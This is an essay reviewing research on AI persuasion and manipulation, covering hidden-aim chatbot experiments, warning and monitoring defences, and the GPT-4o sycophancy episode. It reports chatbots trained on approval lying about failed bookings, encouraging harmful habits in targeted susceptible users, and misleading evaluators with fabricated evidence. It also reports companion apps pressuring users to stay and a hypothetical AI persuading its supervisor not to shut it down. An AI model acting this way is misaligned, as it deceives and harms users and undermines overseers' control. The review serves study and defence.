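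Persuading someone with accurate, relevant facts is normally not wrong, and may leave them better informed. But the facts in these conversations weren't always accurate, and participants rarely noticed. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Science News reports that in a separate British study of nearly 77,000 people, telling chatbots to supply plenty of facts raised their persuasive effect from about 8.3 points to almost 11. The same kind of instruction lowered the accuracy of one model, GPT-4o, from roughly 80 per cent to 60 per cent.

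Suppose the AI gives the supervisor 37 claims about the hospital in a quarter of an hour. She can inspect and reject any one of them, as rational persuasion requires, but she can't check them all before she decides. If they are all true and nothing important is missing, the AI has disclosed what it should. It is less clear whether she understands the claims well enough to consent, since a patient who gets 37 facts about an operation in 14 minutes may remember almost none of them.

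### An AI with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that posed as a helper while steering people towards a bad choice. Some of the 233 participants played users choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. Others played users deciding how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a suspiciously cheap product that probably didn't exist or blaming oneself for everything.

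Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with one of three randomly assigned versions of an AI based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version secretly earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same aim and a list of established manipulation techniques, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency. All three had information about the participant's personality.

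| What participants did | Neutral AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best purchase | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to a harmful way of coping | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best way of coping | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral AI and 62.3 per cent with the AI that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. The differences in harmful switches between the manipulative and neutral versions were between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

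The list of techniques added almost nothing, so a secret aim seems to have been enough. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google (2026) found something similar on a larger scale, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, investment or health supplements, and compared the model with one-sided information cards. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies then contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal.

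Yet on policy, the extra tactics made no detectable difference, and both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. The tactics did help in some other cases, such as reversing people's preferences between supplements, though not between investments. So counting guilt trips in a transcript would give an inspector only a rough idea of how successfully the AI had steered someone.

People in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues were also choosing for an imaginary user, whose budget and needs the researchers had set. In the shopping problems, the AI probably changed what participants believed about the products, but not the needs they were trying to meet. Nobody had to spend money, so participants lost nothing by choosing carelessly. The experiment shows that a trusted adviser can mislead people about how to get what they want, which can invalidate consent, but it doesn't show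 that an adviser can make them want new things.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

The simplest defence would be to tell people that they are talking to a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI had written it, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

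Knowing that the adviser is an AI may even increase its appeal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody, and everyone knew which kind of adviser they had. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they did with the money.

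This result looks quite different from that of the Save the Children experiment, where the AI more than tripled the canvassers' effect. Disclosure might explain the difference, but so might the larger sum, the different charity, or the Save the Children AI's instructions to raise money. Researchers would have to run the same fundraising conversation with and without disclosure to separate these explanations.

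### Warning people of its aim

Telling people that an AI may be trying to persuade them reduces its influence more than telling them only that it is an AI. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short notice explaining that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice cut the average change in people's attitudes by about 48 per cent, from about 8 points to about 4.

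In the second experiment, also telling some participants which position the AI would argue for produced no detectable further benefit. A general notice that the AI might be biased seems to have provided most of the benefit, perhaps because the AI's position became obvious once it began to argue. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so they hadn't simply stopped believing chatbots.

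An AI can persuade people even when they know that is its aim. Participants in Lin's voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and many still shifted their views.

Warnings seem to do less when people are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each picked a book to receive. The researchers had marked a fifth of the catalogue at random as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. These are the shares who did:

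| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. People may have resisted less than in the political experiments because they had less to defend. Someone who has long supported stricter housing rules has reasons ready when a chatbot argues against those rules, but someone looking for a thriller may have no firm preference. Since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, a label also gave readers no reason to expect a worse book. The supervisor is more like the political participants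 if she has a clear reason for shutting the AI down, and more like the readers if she has been told to do it and doesn't much mind.

Warning people that an AI is biased can also make them less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was told to stay truthful and argue for the view most academic economists accept. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who gave it up completely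 fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

These people wrote and argued more, but most of the AI's influence remained. Making people suspicious can also do harm. In the example, if the supervisor's employer warns her that the AI wants to stay on, she may resist its appeals to guilt but also dismiss an accurate report that patients depend on it. A good defence would help her tell the two apart, and a smaller average shift doesn't show that a defence does this.

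### Pointing out the tactics as they happen

Some researchers have built tools that comment on a conversation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface called DISARM labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words, and explained the tactic and the interest it might serve. People with the interface moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's objective than people without it. They also thought the AI was less ethical and less reliable.

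In early interviews with 12 people, hardly anyone used a detailed panel beside the chat, but they paid attention to short labels under the messages. One person had felt that the AI was pushing but couldn't tell how until they read the label. The supervisor lacks this kind of help during her hour with the AI, and she can feel sorry for the tired nurse without asking why the nurse keeps coming up.

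A smaller experiment suggests that timing matters too. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in something they hadn't asked for. A separate AI, shown as an animated dog, watched for these tactics. Without help, people followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Alerts when a tactic was used reduced this to 53.7 per cent. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. Nor did alerts that also made them write a response, which left compliance at 63.0 per cent. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

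The dog is a second AI that only comments on the first, but a second AI could also argue the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that people reached more truthful answers when they heard two AIs argue for opposite answers than when they heard one AI consultant. Those questions had correct answers, though, and the supervisor's question about what she wants may not have one. An opposing adviser could still catch something that the warning tools miss, because they detect suspicious words, and some of the most effective steering works by leaving things out. An alert about a message's tone won't reveal that the hospital has a backup system, but a second adviser might, provided that it had its own sources and the first AI couldn't influence it. The second adviser could also mislead the supervisor, and if two fluent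 advisers disagreed, she might simply trust the one she liked more.

### Teaching people to resist

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection and proposed that exposure to a weak form of an argument helps people resist a stronger one later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this "inoculation" theory to AI and argues that people need to experience AI's failures, not just learn facts about them. It draws on research on other media, including a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques.

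Recognising a technique doesn't always improve people's judgement, though. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five earlier studies, with 7,286 participants in all, in which inoculation taught people to spot emotional manipulation but didn't make them better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from posts, videos and articles, which can't change tactics when a reader objects. It's still unclear whether weeks of practice against a persuasive chatbot would help ordinary users. Nobody tested whether the debaters' eight hours of coaching in persuasion also made them harder to persuade.

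People might also learn from ordinary experience which assistants to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions about science, logic and probability, and had each of them discuss five with an assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust their assistant, following the reliable one 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without the answers, they did not learn this, and followed the assistant that was always wrong 48 per cent of the time and the one that was always right 38 per cent.

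Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best. Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This is discouraging for anyone whose wants an AI is steering, because wants can't be checked against a correct answer. A supervisor who follows bad advice about a server may see it crash, but if the AI talks her into wanting something, she may never see any evidence that she was steered badly.

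### Whether the changes last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the policies again. The AI's average effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Science News reports that Lin and colleagues found weaker but still visible effects on American voters after a month.

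If most changes wear off within a year, one conversation is unlikely to change a person deeply for long. But many decisions take effect at once. If the supervisor wants the AI on for just one evening, it will stay on that night, and a contract she signs that evening will remain in force after she stops wanting it. People also talk to the same assistant many times, and these experiments hardly test that. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions that still need research.

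### Whether people notice, and whether they approve

Few people notice that an AI has steered them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 8 and 29 per cent of those who talked to an AI with a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, depending on the version and the type of problem. At least three-quarters called the AI helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about motives, so more people may have had unspoken suspicions. But Salvi and colleagues did ask their readers about bias. Only 22.3 per cent of those whose chatbot openly pushed sponsored books reported any, compared with 14.6 per cent of those whose chatbot concealed its aim.

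People can also resist manipulation without being able to point to it. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though they had a way to do so. The alerts led people to follow fewer steered recommendations, but not to flag more manipulative messages or report more awareness afterwards. A supervisor who says she noticed nothing may therefore still have resisted some of the manipulation.

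The book experiment comes closest to testing whether people later endorse their choices. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or exchange it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books they had promoted and let participants choose again. In the groups where a chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, so the large majority stood by their choice.

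This is some evidence that people can live with a choice once they know how an AI influenced it. But about two-thirds had preferred the dollar before they learned of the influence, and those who kept the book didn't necessarily approve of the chatbot. Like Chwang's traveller, who was glad to have missed the plane, someone can enjoy the book and still feel wronged. The conversation about thrillers also hadn't changed what the readers thought of being manipulated, so they could reconsider by the standards they already had. The supervisor no longer has that protection after her second hour. No experiment appears to have tested whether people approve once an AI has changed the standards they would judge it by, and it would be hard to run one without changing people's standards in this way.

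## Experiments in training AI on users' approval

In most experiments on people, researchers told the AI to persuade or gave it a hidden aim. An AI might start steering people without such instructions if its training rewarded replies that people approved of. Formal models predict this, and since 2024 researchers have trained real language models to see whether it happens.

Suppose the supervisor rates the report the AI writes each evening. The AI could raise its rating by telling her what she wants to hear, such as by praising her decisions. It could mislead her by leaving a failed backup out of the report. Or it could change what she wants, perhaps by persuading her that only fussy people care about backups, so that a careless report satisfies her. The error log would reveal the omitted failure, but the failure won't bother her if she no longer cares about backups.

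### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all their tests.

In each round, the chatbot held short conversations, and the simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on both groups, without ever telling it to manipulate anyone, and began the next round with the adjusted version.

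| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket, with a booking tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | The conversation after a risk that had turned out well | To leave out the dangers, so that the user took the risk |
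| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist who bought too many lottery tickets and was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Models from another family, Gemma 2, including one more than three times as large, also learned harmful behaviour.

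The chatbot told people what they wanted to hear in the pharmacist and political-question examples, and it misled them about quality when it lied about bookings. The advice setting comes closer to changing what someone wants, since a user who was unsure about online bingo might end up playing. But the chatbot left out the dangers, so it may have changed only what the user believed about bingo. Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values.

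### Singling out the susceptible

Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problem experiment with only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarding harmful advice. Notes on these users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

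The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users without being told who they were. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the notes distinguished them from the others only by favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red and to treat those who liked blue properly. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out the difference from the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of the susceptible users and 20 per cent of the others.

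A developer could easily miss this. Training hardly changed the chatbots' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and didn't change them at all when 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Similarly, if an AI appealed to guilt only with people who feel guilty easily, a colleague who rarely feels guilty would find nothing wrong when testing it before the supervisor used it.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

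Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problem setting. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

Next, the researchers had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed these remarks, even though its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

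This failure matters for AI designed to satisfy preferences, because someone who no longer wants a ticket won't complain about not getting one. A filter against lies had encouraged the chatbot to try to change what the user wanted instead. The effect was small and perhaps brief, but it is the closest these experiments come to showing an AI that makes people easier to satisfy.

### What simulated users can show

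The simulated users approved of harmful replies partly because the researchers had set them up to. But the chatbot still had to learn which replies earned approval and which users to treat differently, and it had to overcome its safety training. The experiments show that an ordinary training method can produce this behavior when the feedback rewards it.

The experiments can't show how many real people would give such feedback, or how many would follow the advice. They also can't show whether a new want would last or fade, because simulated users don't exist after the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risks that reliably turn out well.

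Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the simulation, where one conversation in eight received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Meta, about one chatbot message in a thousand receives a heart emoji (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Scarce feedback might make a 2 per cent minority harder to find, although a large company has far more conversations to learn from.

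### Misleading real people about quality

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested trained models on real evaluators. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with a scoring model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments in one version and from their general ratings of chatbots in another. They rewarded a second model, which wrote programs, for passing two easy tests, since people checking code tend to rely on a few simple tests.

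Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The table compares their performance before and after the model's training.

| Task | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scored on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
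| Reading, scored on general ratings | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work had hardly improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests evaluators thought of. The evaluators wanted correct answers throughout, but both models misled them about the quality of the work.

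The evaluators' mistakes were real, but it's less clear that normal training would have caused them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the scoring model never saw the passage each question was about. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which they estimate was too little to answer roughly 88 per cent of the questions. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound convincing.

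When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose above 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back close to guessing. In the original set-up, accuracy had declined as the model's score rose. That no longer happened, even with the passages cut, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the decline. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators.

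The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that developers commonly cut long texts in training, and that their own experiment withheld the passage from the scoring model to imitate people who have no time to check. The second point is reasonable, since the supervisor can't check everything in her evening report either. But a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the scoring model read the passage. The critics don't doubt that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users.

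A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), gives the general finding some support. In its experiments, training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On a set of shopping problems, the training also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

*RLHS* (2025) tested a remedy on real people, who used a chatbot to shop for items with particular features, such as an 8K screen. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, and another on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. People initially rated the first slightly higher, but after learning how their choice had turned out, they were significantly more satisfied with the second.

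Hindsight works here because the shopper still wants 8K when she finds out what she bought. It wouldn't help if the chatbot had talked her out of caring about resolution.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on users' reactions. They built a model to predict which replies would get a heart, gave its predictions some weight in training alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users, with at least a million messages for each version. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them, a small absolute increase from about 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of messages.

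The chatbot became more cheerful, and its score for helpfulness fell by 16 per cent. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also said goodbye too often, sometimes in reply to gibberish, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The chatbot learned to say what real users like to hear, but the experiment counted only their reactions, so we can't tell from it whether they came to want anything different.

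Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small bias in ratings can grow. (Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) In an idealised form of training, the new probability of each answer y is proportional to

p(y) × e^(βr(y))

where p is the old probability, r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes for high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and agreement scores one point more than correction. With β = 1, it will agree 54 per cent of the time, and with β = 2, 76 per cent. If it had never agreed, training of this kind would have had nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop it from increasing.

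Sycophancy also has causes other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so when a professor suggested it than when an unreliable stranger did.

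The models rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected until developers trained them to imitate example answers, which came before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in one family of models and increased it in another. If the user named a different answer, the later versions abandoned between 61 and 100 per cent of their correct answers. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so larger ones that reason at length may behave differently. But a developer who stopped using approval ratings would probably still have a sycophantic model.

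### Whether any model has learned to change lasting wants

No published experiment appears to have shown a model learning to change people's lasting preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research that found recommender systems can have incentives to influence users in harmful ways, but finding such incentives doesn't show that real people were lastingly changed.

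The experiments so far gave AI models little chance to learn to change what users want. In the formal models, an AI often gains from changing someone only if it plans several steps ahead, but the simulated conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbots behaved no worse than with shorter conversations. A heart or a thumbs-up also rewards only what pleases the user now. Han and colleagues suggest trying signals such as whether users keep coming back, which would reward slow influence more directly, though they found these long-term signals harder to predict.

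To settle the question, researchers would have to record what people wanted, let them talk for months to a model that was learning from their approval, and compare them with people whose assistant was not learning from them. They would need to find that people's wants had shifted towards whatever the model could easily supply, that training had strengthened the behaviour that caused the shift, and that the new wants lasted after the conversations ended. Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly for ethical reasons, which would apply even more strongly to this experiment.

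## What is seen in deployed AI systems

Millions of people already talk for months to AI systems trained partly on users' approval. Without a comparison group, these conversations can't establish whether AI changes what people want in the long term, but they show what people ask AI for and what responses they approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*.

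Researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. Or she might let it write a public comment that doesn't express her view. Of the three, the pressure on her values comes closest to changing what she wants.

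To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones for them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, so the rates are approximate.

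The grades measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. A user who lets Claude make all her moral judgements counts as a severe case even if its advice happens to match her own values.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At these rates, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

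About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. Fewer than 1 per cent of conversations on software development did, and these accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

In the conversations about values, people almost always asked Claude to judge whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude sometimes called the partner toxic and told them to leave. People rarely argued back. But the study doesn't show that Claude was aiming for a particular change, as steering requires. Much of what it found may be deference, which can be reasonable, as when a patient relies on a doctor.

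### What the ratings imply about consent

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern in user ratings changed when the transcript showed that harm had probably occurred. When users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgement in a way that didn't fit their values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some had sent a former partner or a relative a message that Claude had written, and regretted it immediately. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average, and most of them went on believing it.

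A person who sends a bad message soon sees the reply, but someone who comes to believe that her colleagues are spying on her may never get such a clear correction, and may treat each new coincidence as further proof. A change in values is even harder to notice. In the random sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. They warn that some cases may have gone undetected, because their method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation.

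Approval is poor evidence of valid consent when consent is most in doubt. A user who liked a conversation may give it a thumbs-up whether or not she understood what was happening. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to rate a conversation again weeks later, which would have been a better test of whether users still endorsed it. But the ratings don't show that these users' consent was invalid either. Many people may truly want an adviser who gives a firm answer, and the people who rate conversations may be unusual.

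Training on these ratings risks encouraging the conversations that score well, though it doesn't have to. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. On 360 prompts designed to invite distorting answers, choosing the answers it scored highest made distorting answers neither much more nor much less common. The scoring model did not reproduce the tilt in the raw ratings, but it offered little protection against such answers.

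### The GPT-4o update and the campaign to keep the model

OpenAI learned that approval can be misleading when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release and restored an earlier version.

OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Researchers had produced the same effect by training chatbots on simulated users, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small group of users who had tried it and seemed to like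 it.

The earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in use until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Many users protested, some under the slogan "keep4o", and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. A second campaign began in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because users who didn't pay could no longer choose it.

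Like the supervisor after her conversation, the campaigners wanted an AI to keep running when the people in charge planned to retire it. Was the campaigners' wish their own?

On one reading, the campaign came from an attachment that GPT-4o's warmth had produced. Some users described losing the model as losing a friend or a partner. Sharma and colleagues found similar attachments to Claude, including users who kept "memory files" to preserve the AI's identity across conversations. They also cite research on an online community for people with AI partners, several of whom had started using the AI for practical tasks and weren't looking for a companion. If approval-based training made GPT-4o more endearing, that training may have helped create the demand behind the campaign.

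But the people who campaigned for GPT-4o may simply have valued a good product. OpenAI reported that people liked it for creative work and preferred its conversational style. In 1985 Coca-Cola's customers campaigned against a new recipe until the company brought back the old one, and their campaign can be explained without manipulation. An attachment can also be a person's own even if they didn't form it through careful deliberation. Most people don't choose their friends that way, and a friend's warmth is a good reason to want to keep the friendship.

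The philosophers' tests mostly favour the campaigners. OpenAI had publicly explained how ratings made its model flatter people, so those who had read the explanation and still wanted GPT-4o knew something about where their wish came from and didn't feel alienated from it. Weimer's condition, that a person must be able to reconsider when she has good reason to, is harder to check. A writer who tried the new model for a month and went back to the old one would meet it, but someone who couldn't bear to try anything else might not. Both kinds of people probably took part in the campaign, and a petition doesn't show which is which.

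Neither interpretation requires that the model wanted to survive. A system that people enjoy will gain defenders whether or not it seeks them, and those defenders make it harder for a developer to withdraw it.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 real farewells on popular companion apps. In well over a third, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as saying the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss by leaving, or acting as though they needed its permission to go.

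The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A developer who counts messages would record a success when someone sends five more to tell an app that it is being rude, even though that person has not meaningfully agreed to stay.

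These tactics steer people by pressure, and people often noticed it. The tactics also led participants to call the app manipulative and to say they were more likely to stop using it. So the apps most open to criticism may be easier to resist than a pleasant assistant that never objects when a user leaves. One of the apps, designed for wellbeing, didn't use the tactics at all, which suggests that they result from choices in design or training and are avoidable in a companion app.

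### Delusions during long conversations

Case reports describe people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether this was real, and it assured him it was. His doubts returned after he put the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which answered that it was very unlikely to be true.

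Brooks's case shows that a person who actively checks can still be misled if he checks with the same source. It also supports having a second, independent adviser. Sharma and colleagues found conversations that unfolded similarly. Users said they were prophets or were being watched by relatives or government agencies, Claude emphatically confirmed this, and the users built on each confirmation. In most groups of conversations that distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

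Cases like these show that something can happen, but not how often. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The 0.076 per cent in the Claude study is similar but measures something different, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people and included those in which Claude had merely made up information.

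Neither rate shows how many delusions chatbots cause, since some people would have become ill anyway and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people develop delusions without using a chatbot. Even if a chatbot causes no new cases, it could make an existing illness worse by agreeing with a frightened person, and its developer has reason to prevent that.

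### Why laboratory persuasion hasn't produced large effects in the world

These harms involve people who came to an AI with their own concerns. Campaigns and governments can use models like those that beat human experts at persuasion in experiments, but their deliberate attempts to persuade people have had much less visible success. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 per cent of the spending. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

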